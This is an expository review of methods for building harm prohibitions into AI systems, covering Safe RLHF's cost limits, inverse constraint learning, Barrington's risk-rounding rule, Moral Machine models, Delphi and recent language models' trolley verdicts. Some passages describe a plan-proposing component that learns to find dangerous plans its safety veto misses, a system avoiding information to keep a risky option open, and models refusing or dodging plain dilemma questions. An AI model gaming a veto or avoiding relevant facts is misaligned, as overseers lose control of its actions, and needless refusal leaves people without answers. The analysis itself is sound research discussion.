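*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness by having workers compare each pair of answers twice. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training an AI system on a reward model. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a full answer wins the helpfulness comparison and a refusal wins the harmlessness comparison. Workers also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

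The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The labels push the cost above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. This gives the cost model a fixed boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers, which an ordinary reward model lacks. But because the workers judged help and harm separately, their judgements don't show how much help would justify a harm, so the developers have to decide that themselves.

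Dai and colleagues first wrote down a strict requirement that no answer may have a cost above zero. This was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and set the limit by hand. Training then maximises

average helpfulness − λ × (average cost − limit)

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it works as a price on each unit of harm. Training raises it while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to questions with images, gives the update as

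ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + rate × old λ × (average cost − limit)

With λ at 1 and a rate of 0.1, λ rises to 1.22 if the average cost is 2 above the limit and falls to 0.90 if it is 1 below.

Suppose a system has two possible answers to a question. The harmful one has a helpfulness of 6 and a cost of 3, and the safe one has a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of −1. The table shows each answer's helpfulness minus λ times its cost.

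| Price λ | Harmful answer | Safe answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | harmful |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | neither |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | safe |

If the limit on average cost is zero, the best policy gives the harmful answer a quarter of the time. Its average cost is then 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, and the matching Lagrange multiplier is 1. The policy meets the limit because the negative costs of very safe answers offset the positive costs of harmful ones.

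The adjustable penalty does have an advantage over a fixed one, because it keeps average harm at the limit even when harmful answers become more helpful. Suppose the harmful answer's helpfulness rises from 6 to 10. The adjustable penalty then settles at 2 per unit of harm, and the system still gives the harmful answer a quarter of the time. With a fixed penalty of 1.5 per unit, the system would switch from never giving the harmful answer to always giving it.

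The constraint does not stop the model from trading harm for helpfulness in individual cases. At any point in training, the penalty for a given amount of harm is the same for every question, so the model learns to use the permitted harm where it adds the most helpfulness. The penalty also stops adjusting when training ends. A system that has learned this trade-off could still accept a serious harm if someone offers it a larger benefit than any it met in training.

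Dai and colleagues trained a small language model in three rounds, which reduced its share of harmful answers from 53% to 2.45%, according to human labels. They also tried seven fixed penalties. Very small penalties sacrificed harmlessness, very large ones sacrificed helpfulness, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable penalty. In the last round, however, the cost model matched the human safety labels only about 86% of the time, and training can enforce the limit only on what the cost model measures.

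Later work keeps the limit but enforces it differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's parameters. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user still specifies the limit.

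*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses a chance constraint, which limits how often harm may exceed a set level. This prevents many safe answers from making up for a harmful one. But a limit on frequency alone treats all harms above the level alike, so the designer has to choose both a level and a frequency, and may need further limits for catastrophes.

Some methods don't adjust the penalty for violating the constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes one that tries several fixed penalties and another that relabels comparisons so that an answer that violates safety guidelines always loses. Relabelling makes the data unanimous by design, but the model can't learn from it how to treat a harm that nobody has labelled.

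### Learning from what people avoid

A model could also learn prohibitions from what people do, rather than from their judgements, through a method called inverse constraint learning. Hüyük and colleagues cite versions by Chou, Berenson and Özay (2018) and by Scobee and Sastry (2020). The designer gives the learner a goal and a set of demonstrations. The learner works out how someone would pursue that goal with no constraints, and looks for acts that would have served the goal but that the demonstrators avoided.

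Suppose drivers want to reach a town quickly, a route across a school playground would save them ten minutes, and an unconstrained driver would take it half the time. If ten drivers in a row go round, the evidence favours a constraint by about 1,000 to 1 (2¹⁰).

The same drivers also avoid running over people on the pavement, but they had almost nothing to gain by hitting them. If an unconstrained driver would run someone over once in a thousand journeys, ten journeys without a killing favour a constraint by only 1.01 to 1, and a thousand favour it by 2.7 to 1. It would take about 7,000 such journeys to give as much evidence of a constraint against killing pedestrians as ten journeys give of one against crossing playgrounds. When nobody was tempted to do something, the fact that nobody did it is weak evidence of a constraint, however terrible the act. To learn a ban on killing this way, developers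 would need records of people who could have gained a lot by killing and refused. Sacrificial dilemmas offer large gains from killing, but the people who answer them only say what they would do.

Demonstrations also provide little evidence of how stringent a constraint is. A driver who won't cross the playground to save ten minutes might do it to get a dying passenger to hospital. In the versions that Hüyük and colleagues describe, the designer decides before seeing any data that each act is either forbidden or allowed, so any constraint the learner finds is absolute.

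The learner also needs the right goal. If its goal were only to save lives, it would classify a fear of revenge, like the one suggested for the Yali, as a moral prohibition.

### A priority and a limit lead to different behaviour

Safe RLHF sets a limit on harm, while LORI ranks considerations by priority. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the best policies under each approach. A system that ranks safety first, or has a limit of zero, avoids all risk when it can. A system with a limit above zero, or with a penalty instead of a limit, may take a dangerous shortcut.

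The two approaches also differ when every option carries some risk. A limit of zero then rules out every option, whereas a system that ranks safety first chooses the least risky one.

A limit can also make the best action in one situation depend on how often other situations arise. Suppose a delivery system's risk of killing someone may average at most 1% per journey. It has two depots, each with a short cut that carries a 2% risk. The northern short cut saves an hour, but the southern one saves only ten minutes. If half of the journeys start at each depot, the system should always take the northern short cut and never the southern one. If every journey starts in the south, it should take the southern short cut half the time, choosing at random.

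A pedestrian near the southern depot is therefore safe only because the system can use its allowance elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she has a right not to be killed. A system that ranks safety first never makes her safety depend on such an allowance. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, under modest assumptions, an ordering always has a single policy that is best from every starting point and needs no randomness. They trace the difference between an ordering and a limit to the axioms of expected utility, since an ordering gives up only continuity, while a limit also gives up independence.

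They also note that training a system to follow an ordering is still difficult. This may be one reason language model developers have mostly used limits, which fit easily into existing training methods.

### How much risk may an absolute rule allow?

A system that always chooses the action least likely to kill someone would not drive an ambulance. Treating a killing as infinitely bad doesn't help either, because any chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad on average. Careful driving and deliberate murder would therefore get the same score.

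An absolutist could instead permit risks below some level, but she would have to choose the level, and many permitted risks can add up to a large one. In 2006, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made the treatment of risk a central objection to absolutist theories.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes that the system calculate how severely each act can be expected to violate its duties, round the result to the nearest multiple of some unit, and prefer the act with the lowest rounded value. For killing, the measure could be the expected number of people killed. If several acts tie for lowest, the system chooses the one with the best expected consequences.

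With a unit of 0.04, a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the choice depends on the benefits. A 3% risk rounds to 0.04, so the act ranks below any option that rounds to zero, whatever its benefits. A 1% risk of killing 100 people is one expected death, which rounding leaves unchanged. The rule therefore forbids a gamble that most participants in Ryazanov's missile study accepted.

Rounding improves on ignoring small probabilities because a small chance of killing a billion people still counts for more than the same chance of killing one. It also avoids the circle that LORI's tolerance can produce. In the earlier example, plans A and B have risks below 1%, and C has a risk above 1%. With a unit of 0.02, A and B round to zero and C rounds to 0.02, so the order is B, then A, then C.

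The drawback is a sharp jump. With a unit of 0.04, any benefit can justify raising the risk from zero to 1.9%, but no benefit can justify raising it from 1.9% to 2.1%. Barrington considers this jump desirable, because a system that always let benefits justify a little more risk would be maximising expected value.

In his 2022 thesis, Barrington used a filter instead. He gave a killing a value of −10 million and rejected any act whose expected violation was worse than −1,000, which allows a risk of killing of up to one in 10,000. The system then picked the best remaining act. Barrington left open what it should do if the filter rejects every act. With rounding, the system can always choose an act, because some option always has the lowest rounded figure.

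Neither version includes a way to choose the number. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington says the context determines the rounding unit. He also accepts that a system might split one forbidden killing into many acts that each carry a small risk, and suggests using a finer unit once the system has taken some risks. What the system may do would then depend on what it had done before, so one that had used up its risk allowance on deliveries might have to refuse to drive an injured person to hospital. Developers would also have to decide whether thousands of copies of the same system share one allowance.

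### The revolver case

Barrington tests his proposal on a case in which Ronnie is aiming a 100-chamber revolver at Amber. Ronnie knows that one chamber is loaded. If that chamber is in line to fire, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody's life is at stake. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill, and we assume that a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero.

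If Ronnie knew the loaded chamber was in line, he would have to refuse, because no number of lives would justify the killing. If he knew it wasn't, he should also refuse, because he would be frightening Amber for nothing. Yet because he doesn't know, he should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you should choose an act whether or not something is true, you should choose it when you don't know.

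Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this, because uncertainty makes the risk small enough for the duty not to apply, while the possible benefit remains. He thinks absolutists have to give up either the sure-thing principle or transitivity, given some plausible assumptions. LORI's tolerance violates transitivity.

In *another thought on consequentializing*, the philosopher Pruss (2022) offers one reason to tolerate small risks. He guesses that someone who is very likely to kill an innocent person sets his will against that person's life, while someone who takes a small risk of killing does not. This fits ordinary driving, where the journey is worth making only if it goes well. It fits Ronnie's case badly, because his shot can save lives only if it kills Amber.

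An AI system built this way could also have a reason to avoid finding out whom its plans would kill. Suppose Ronnie can check the chamber before he decides. If he checks, he will refuse whatever he finds, and there is a 1% chance that many people will die as a result. If he doesn't check, he may shoot and save them. Both plans round to zero, so he should choose the one with better expected consequences, which is not to check. A developer could forbid the system from avoiding such information, but would then need a rule about how much it must investigate.

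Barrington discusses two other objections. The first is that anyone who violates the axioms of expected utility can be led through a series of choices that leaves her worse off by her own standards. He replies that an absolutist doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes, so a worse outcome isn't always a failure by her standards. This reply works when she gives up a benefit to avoid a killing, but is less convincing when she refuses free information to keep her options open.

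The second objection is that advanced AI systems will learn to maximise expected value anyway, because doing so is rewarded. Barrington replies that this depends on what developers reward. They could punish a system for recommending a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survives and the headache goes away. They could also train one part of the system to propose plans and another to veto those that are too risky. The first part would then learn that vetoed plans get no reward.

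But the part that proposes plans would also get a higher reward if it found dangerous plans that the veto missed. Barrington acknowledges that such systems would look for loopholes. If developers train the veto on human judgements, it will have the usual gaps in scope, and they will have to choose another number, its cut-off.

### What separation changes

| Design | What it learns from people | What the designer sets |
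|---|---|---|
| LORI | the rewards, their order and the tolerance | the number and form of the rewards |
| Safe RLHF | separate scores for help and harm | the categories of harm and the limit on average cost |
| Inverse constraint learning | which acts are forbidden | the goal, and that each constraint is absolute |
| Barrington's rounding, with a trained veto | which plans violate a duty, and how badly | the rounding unit |

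Only LORI learns its tolerance from people's choices, and it can learn only the tolerance that fits the decisions in its data. The others need a designer to decide how much harm or risk is acceptable, or to assume that none is.

This is still better than a single penalty. Suppose a system subtracts 10,000 lives for each killing. It will accept up to about a 1% risk of killing someone when an act saves 100 people, and up to about a 50% risk when it saves 5,000. If the system instead rejects any act with more than a 1% risk and ranks the rest by benefit, the limit is 1% in both cases. No benefit, real or mistaken, can make it accept an act that is certain to kill someone. A limit on the average across acts, as in Safe RLHF, protects less because the system can take higher risks where the benefits are largest while staying within it.

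Developers could ask people what the allowance should be, but their answers might not take the form of a fixed allowance. Participants in Ryazanov's study of uncertain deaths weighed the risk against the benefit, so a developer who set a fixed allowance would impose a stricter kind of rule than most of them followed.

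## What did models trained directly on human moral verdicts learn?

From 2018 to 2021, before general-purpose language models took over much of this work, researchers trained several models directly on people's moral verdicts. None of these models learned a reliable ban on killing innocent people. Models of choices about driverless cars represented every moral principle as a weight, and a single extra life could outweigh the weight against intervening. Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million written judgements, rejected most sacrifices of one person for others, but it made mistakes about killing that people rarely make.

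### Forty million choices about driverless cars

Visitors to the Moral Machine website, which also ran the 42-country trolley survey, mainly chose what a driverless car should do when its brakes failed. The car could stay in its lane and kill one group, or swerve and kill another. In some scenes both groups were pedestrians, and in others one group was inside the car. The scenes used 20 kinds of character, including a girl, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. Pedestrians could be crossing legally, crossing illegally, or crossing where there was no signal. The site collected about forty million choices from people in over 200 countries.

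In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a value model from these choices. They described each character by features such as "old", "female" or "non-human", and gave every feature a weight. An outcome's score is the sum of the feature weights of everyone it spares, plus weights for facts such as crossing on a red light. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the two outcomes' scores into the probability that a visitor chooses to swerve.

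Each visitor has her own weights in this model, but a session had only 13 scenes, too few to estimate a person's weights from her answers alone. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that the weights of people in the same group, such as a country, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the group's average. The model estimates the group's average and each person's weights together. When there is little evidence about a person, her estimated weights stay close to the group's average. The model also learns which weights tend to go together, so if a visitor gives infants a high weight, it can raise its estimate of the weight she gives pregnant women.

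To test this, the researchers fitted the model to each visitor's first eight choices and predicted the other five. Its accuracy improved as they added visitors, up to 128, and it did better than versions without groups or without individual weights. When they treated visitors as unrelated, adding more didn't help.

Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American visitors took to answer. People were slowest in the scenes where the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50%, as we would expect if they were weighing the two sides. But a person torn between two strict rules might hesitate too, so the timing doesn't show that every principle was open to trade-offs.

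### Why every principle becomes a weight

A formula that adds up weights cannot forbid an act outright. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, fitted formulas of this type to the Moral Machine data. In one that they used for comparison, each man spared adds 0.69 to an outcome's score, and having to swerve subtracts 0.27. The formula also has terms for particular mixtures of characters, but none applies when the groups contain only men and there is no crossing signal. For those cases, the weights give the following predictions.

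| Men in the car's path | Men in the other lane | Predicted share who swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 92% |

The weight against swerving is this model's version of the distinction between doing and allowing harm. With one man in each lane, it leads the model to predict that most people would stay in lane. One more man in the car's path outweighs it, so the model has learned only a very weak rule against intervening.

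A larger weight would only change how many characters it takes to override the rule. The scenes show only a few characters on each side, so the data couldn't distinguish a very large weight from a refusal to swerve no matter how many characters swerving would save.

Giving each person separate weights, as Kim and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because no finite weight describes someone who would never swerve into a bystander. The model also assumes that weights are normally distributed, which makes extreme weights very rare, so it would attribute some of this person's refusals to chance. Nichols and Mallon's results suggest that a sizeable minority refuses to kill whatever the benefit. If so, a normal distribution is a poor assumption, because it has only one peak and the refusers would form a separate cluster.

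Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, similarly questioned whether individual weights lie close to a group norm with few people at the extremes. She also doubted the data, because visitors to a website that resembles a game may get bored or not take the choices seriously. She refitted the model to data from a German laboratory study in which 201 people drove a virtual car towards human figures and chose a lane. The model predicted their choices with 82% accuracy. Sivill then added principles from deontology, the family of moral theories based on rules and duties, as starting assumptions about the weights. This improved the predictions, but enough contrary data can still overturn such assumptions.

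### Finding a missing rule with a neural network

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to find out which principles a simple formula leaves out. Using the 15.2 million choices between two groups of pedestrians, they began with a formula that had a weight for each kind of character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network on the same choices. The network could combine the facts of a scene in any way that improved its predictions, but its parameters are hard to interpret as moral principles.

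In a dataset this large, many of the formula's biggest errors come from faulty or highly unusual data, so they can be a poor guide to improving it. In one scene, 99% of 649 visitors had apparently chosen to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In the 44 most similar scenes, between 11% and 26% had chosen to kill the people. The neural network, which had learned from all of these scenes, predicted 17% for the odd one. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for scenes where the formula's predictions differed from the network's, worked out what the formula was missing, added it, and repeated the process. They call this method scientific regret minimisation.

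The largest disagreements came from scenes in which the car was heading for a person crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In one of these scenes, the formula predicted that 70% of visitors would kill the person and the network predicted 27%, while 30% actually did. The weights in the comparison formula show how such an error arises. A man counts for 0.54 more than a dog, but the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing total 1.22, so the formula predicts that visitors will usually spare the dog. Visitors seemed to follow a separate rule that people come before animals, whichever lane they are in and whatever the signal. The researchers added that rule, along with preferences in five other comparisons, such as young against old and more people against fewer.

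The new rule predicted that visitors would put criminals before animals, as they did other people, but many did not. When the car was heading for a man crossing illegally and could hit a dog instead, 66% spared the man, but only 37% did when he was a criminal. Agrawal and colleagues had to add an exception for criminals, which removed about 70% of the weight the rule gave to people.

A new experiment with workers on Mechanical Turk tested the exception. In all 18 comparisons, participants spared criminals less often than other people, by 9 to 24 percentage points. But in the scene just described, 63% spared the criminal over the dog, against 37% on the website. The exception therefore seems real, but its strength depends heavily on who answers and perhaps on how seriously they take the question. A model trained on the website's answers would kill the criminal in this scene, and training it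 on the paid workers' answers instead would make it kill the dog.

People also made exceptions for children. When the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally and the alternative was to hit an old man, 64% of the website's visitors spared the boy. In scenes with an additional man on each side, only 52% spared the boy's side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for crossing illegally because he may not know it is wrong, but don't excuse the adult with him.

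This is the closest that any of these projects came to finding a moral rule and its exceptions in data. The network detected the patterns, but the researchers had to recognise them and put them into words. The criminal in these scenes is only crossing the road, so the exception also shows that a learned protection for human life can exclude people who threaten nobody.

The table gives the accuracy of each model on choices that it had not seen in training.

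| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Weights for characters only | 71.9% |
| Both together | 75.6% |
| Both, plus people before animals and the five other preferences | 76.0% |
| Final formula, with exceptions and combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The repairs raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, although they reversed the prediction in some kinds of scene. A tester looking only at overall accuracy could easily have missed that the first formula favoured running people over to spare animals. None of the models could have got much closer to 100%, because visitors disagreed. Even with every answer known, guessing the most common answer to each dilemma is right only 80.4% of the time.

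Agrawal and colleagues call the added rules deontological principles because they don't depend on the results of an act. In the final formula, however, each rule is still a number that other numbers can outweigh. The neural network didn't have to add up weights, so it could have represented a rule that no number of lives overrides, but it predicted no better than the formula. Either visitors as a group followed no such rule, or the scenes gave them no chance to show it.

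### No one on the road is a means

The scenes give visitors little chance to show that they think killing is forbidden. Like Foot's tram driver, the car kills someone whichever way it goes, so a rule against killing doesn't determine which lane to choose. Visitors also can't decline to answer, and they are never asked to weigh a thousand lives against one or to consider a small risk of death.

Hardly any of the scenes involve using a person as a means either. By Thomson's test, the people in the other lane are not means to saving anyone, because swerving would save the same people if that lane were empty. Forty million choices like this therefore contain almost no information about the difference between the switch and footbridge cases.

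The comparison formula represents the footbridge case only as five men in danger and one man who will die if somebody intervenes. It then predicts that 92% of people will push him, but in the 42-country survey only about half of the website's visitors accepted the push. The formula doesn't distinguish the footbridge from the switch, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Developers would need a feature for using someone as a means, and scenes in which that feature varied.

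### From choices to written verdicts

Models that take ordinary language as input don't need a fixed list of features. An early example was the Moral Choice Machine, which Schramowski and colleagues described in 2020. It used a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To score an act such as killing people, it measured whether the question "Should I kill people?" was closer to an answer of yes or no. The same method could rate killing time as harmless. These scores came from ordinary text, without any training on moral verdicts. They reflect how people write about an act and give little idea of what would justify it.

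The Delphi model learned directly from human moral verdicts. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, released it in October 2021 with a website where anyone could type in an act and get a judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a later account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

Delphi began as a language model with 11 billion parameters that had already had extra training on common-sense questions. Its developers then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements they assembled from existing datasets. About 1.5 million came from one dataset on everyday situations, such as ignoring a phone call from a friend. Most of the people who supplied the judgements were educated, white Americans doing paid online work. For each situation, Delphi produces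 a label (good, bad or a matter of discretion) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

Delphi learned many exceptions this way. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations that added details to simple acts. Whenever a detail made people judge an act more or less favourably, Delphi's judgement moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by the right amount.

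Delphi matched human judgements on 92.8% of Norm Bank situations it had not seen in training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't fully teach a language model to predict people's moral judgements. Part of the gap probably arises because Delphi was trained on the dataset's style of question and answer. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers put examples in its prompt.

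The 92.8% score is also weak evidence of what Delphi learned about killing. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or about 1,700 judgements, so most of the test must have been fairly easy. If one question in a thousand were a sacrificial dilemma, a model could get them all wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point.

### How Delphi judged sacrificial dilemmas

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tested Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists had written for people. One of them, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, measures two utilitarian attitudes. Impartial beneficence is the belief that everyone's welfare matters equally, and instrumental harm is the belief that harming someone can be justified for the greater good. Delphi's answers supported impartial beneficence in every scenario and instrumental harm in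 none. Delphi rated torturing an innocent person as wrong even when this would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

Delphi gave a weaker verdict on refusing to torture, which it put in the discretionary class with the phrase "It's expected" rather than labelling it right. Fraser and colleagues read the difference as support for the view that causing harm to one person is worse than letting many be harmed. They therefore predicted that Delphi would reject turning the trolley in the switch case.

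One model trained on human moral verdicts accepted the sacrifice in one dilemma, answering "It's ok". It rejected the sacrifice in the footbridge dilemma, answering "It's not ok", and in eight other dilemmas, including a version of the crying baby dilemma.

These answers are consistent with a rule against using people as a means. But Fraser and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain them, since "push him" sounds more violent than "pull the switch". Delphi's training would have rewarded it for responding to either difference. The loop case would be a useful test, because the agent uses the man's body but touches only a switch. A model that judged the action acceptable in the loop case but wrong in the footbridge case would probably have learned a rule about force.

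Delphi's labels also reveal very little about stringency, meaning how many lives an act would have to save to be justified, because the label "wrong" covers both torture and trivial acts. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi 16 breaches of social convention, such as putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. People had rated such acts 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 wrong, including the ketchup.

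Small changes in wording could also produce contradictions. Delphi disagreed that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to the traditions of society, but also disagreed that such an action may be wrong. People contradict themselves too, but Fraser and colleagues quote Jaques, a critic of the Moral Machine, who wrote that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." They think we should expect more consistency from a system whose judgements could apply to many people.

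Delphi made its most worrying errors when members of the public questioned it on the website. Jiang and colleagues report that it sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make, including in its answers to questions about genocide that creates jobs or serves a greater good. They note that the Norm Bank contains few trade-offs between harms and benefits. Its examples may have taught Delphi that a good purpose can excuse a bad act such as killing, as with the bear and the child, but not how good the purpose has to be.

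### Adding "do not kill" by hand

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of repairing Delphi. In the first, they collected about 78,000 questions from the public website, paid people to correct the answers, and trained a new model, Delphi+, on the results. Delphi+ got 0.7% of statements that various groups of people have basic human rights wrong, compared with 1.3% for Delphi. Most of the new questions concerned race, gender and other social identities, so this test doesn't show whether Delphi+ was any better at judging killings.

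The second repair added rules that people had written down. The philosopher Bernard Gert had tried to list the moral rules that thoughtful people use in everyday life, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Jiang and colleagues built a system, Delphi-Hybrid, that combines ten of his principles with Delphi's own judgements. It works in four steps:

1. It rephrases the act and splits it into parts. "Mass genocide for greater good" becomes "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
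2. It gets Delphi's verdict on the whole act, on each rephrasing and on each part. A second program predicts the act's likely causes and effects, and the written rules use those predictions to produce verdicts of their own.
3. It marks the pairs of verdicts that contradict each other, and searches for the set that keeps as much of the total weight as possible while removing contradictions.
4. It takes a majority vote among the verdicts that are left.

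For mass genocide, the result is negative, because the verdicts on genocide and on killing outvote the verdict on achieving a greater good.

Other verdicts can outweigh "Do not kill" in this system, so the rule is not a prohibition. In the third step, a verdict from a written rule has a weight of 1, while Delphi's verdict on the whole act has a weight of 3. The researchers chose these weights because they worked well on the examples used to develop the system. Another rule compares how strongly the predicted effects suggest killing with how strongly they suggest protecting life, and leans towards a neutral verdict if protection is stronger. A plan that kills one person could therefore pass if its description includes enough about the people it saves.

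Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public website, but 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Delphi-Hybrid also lets developers see which verdicts led to a mistake and change the rule responsible. To ban killing strictly, they could take "do not kill" out of the vote and make it override the result. But the system would then classify killing the bear to save the child as wrong, unless the developers also wrote down which killings the rule covers.

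### Are averaged verdicts a guide to ethics?

Delphi's critics objected to the project itself as well as to its errors. In a passage quoted by Fraser and colleagues, they argued that an average of moral judgements often reflects the majority or the status quo, and is not correct just because it is the average. For example, visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare athletes at the expense of overweight people, but hardly anyone would want a self-driving car to do the same.

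Averaging also hides who disagrees. Fraser and colleagues found that Delphi's answers resembled the moral views of young, liberal, educated Americans, much like the paid online workers who had labelled its data. An earlier study had found that Republicans are more willing than Democrats to accept instrumental harm, so Delphi may reject such harm partly because of who labelled its data.

Some researchers have instead predicted how opinion divides. Fraser and colleagues doubt that this would settle anything, because knowing that 70% of people think an act is right doesn't determine whether a machine should do it. In the footbridge case, Delphi answered that the push is not okay, while opinion in the 42-country survey was split almost evenly. Reporting the split would be more accurate, but a machine on the bridge would still have to choose whether to push the man.

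Jiang and colleagues reply that they designed Delphi to describe people's judgements, which they don't necessarily endorse. They base the project on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's verdicts on particular cases and look for the principles behind them. Starting from other people's verdicts, they argue, leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They accept that the verdicts reflect shared prejudices, and point out that Rawls later wanted principles of justice to correct judgements about cases as well as the other way round. Delphi-Hybrid was their first attempt at this. They say that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how people should act.

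This reply works for a model that only predicts what people will say. It is weaker once somebody uses the model to choose actions, as researchers have already done by using Delphi to steer players in text-based games away from harmful acts. The machine then acts on a prediction of what American online workers would say. Correcting the model with principles also brings back the researchers' own values, since somebody has to choose the rules and decide how much each one counts.

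Jiang and colleagues still recommended teaching morality to AI systems explicitly, but researchers have largely stopped using separate models for moral verdicts. They now mostly test general-purpose language models on sacrificial dilemmas. These models learn about killing from ordinary text and from post-training, so their verdicts are much harder to trace to the people they learned from.

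## How do current language models judge sacrificial dilemmas?

Recent language models nearly always approve of turning the trolley in the switch case, and most of them reject pushing the man off the footbridge. This pattern fits a rule against using people as a means, but some models also lean towards doing nothing, or towards answering "no", in cases where nobody would be killed. A refusal to kill is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a prohibition, unless researchers also test cases where avoiding the killing requires action.

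### The switch, the loop and the footbridge

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, April 2026) tested five models from different companies on 100 moral cases. Each model judged every case three times in an instant mode and three times in a thinking mode, in which it reasons before it answers. The table shows the majority verdicts in instant mode, next to the share of people in the 42-country survey who approved.

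| Model | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| GPT-5.5 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Qwen3.5-397B | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Gemini 3 Flash | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| People who approved | 81% | 72% | 51% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts we would expect from a rule against using someone's body to save others, which forbids both turning the trolley in the loop case and pushing the man off the footbridge. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 accepted turning the trolley in the loop case but not pushing the man. Thomson took the same position in 1985, but a crude rule against shoving people would also produce these answers. Gemini 3 Flash chose the option with the fewest deaths every time.

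The models may partly be repeating what philosophers have written. Madur thinks these famous cases are almost certainly in all five models' training data. When the prompt described only the switch case, GPT-5.5's answer was that the worker was not a means in the same direct way as in "some other trolley variants". This suggests that it had connected the question with the literature. A model that has memorised the standard answers might not apply the same rule to an unfamiliar killing.

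Qwen3.5 called the push wrong "regardless of the consequentialist benefit", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited an inviolable duty. Both explanations describe an absolute prohibition, but with only five lives at stake, a model with an adjustable penalty for killing could produce the same verdicts and explanations.

Some models decline to answer, which researchers can easily mistake for a moral position. In March 2026, Himmelreich asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" (*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*). It answered yes only 14% of the time, but 69% of its responses were refusals or unclear. When he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it answered yes 99% of the time. An earlier study had interpreted GPT-4o's low rate of approval as a sign that it was less utilitarian than one of OpenAI's reasoning models.

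GPT-4o, by comparison, did oppose the push. It never approved in any of Himmelreich's four wordings, and it nearly always said no instead of avoiding the question. Two reasoning models approved more often. When the prompt described the footbridge case in full, o3-mini approved in 71% of its answers and o3 in 43%, though both approved less often in the other wordings. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) showed that even the labels on the options can change a model's moral judgements, so small differences between models mean little.

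### Does thinking first change the verdict?

o3 and o3-mini seem to object less than GPT-4o to pushing the man, which may be due to their reasoning or to other differences between the models, such as their training. Madur's comparison controls for those other differences by using the same model with thinking on and off.

Thinking rarely changed a model's verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed theirs in 1% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 6%, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 8% and Qwen3.5 in 9%. Each model also had to name the ethical theory behind its answer, and the theory it named changed more often, in 9% to 19% of cases. So thinking more often gave a model a new justification for the same verdict than a new verdict.

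The models disagreed about 21 of the 100 cases in instant mode. Thinking brought them slightly closer together on these cases, raising the average number of pairs of models that agreed from 5.4 to 6.7 out of a possible ten. Madur warns that this result would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. In four other cases, all five models had agreed in instant mode, but one gave a different answer after thinking.

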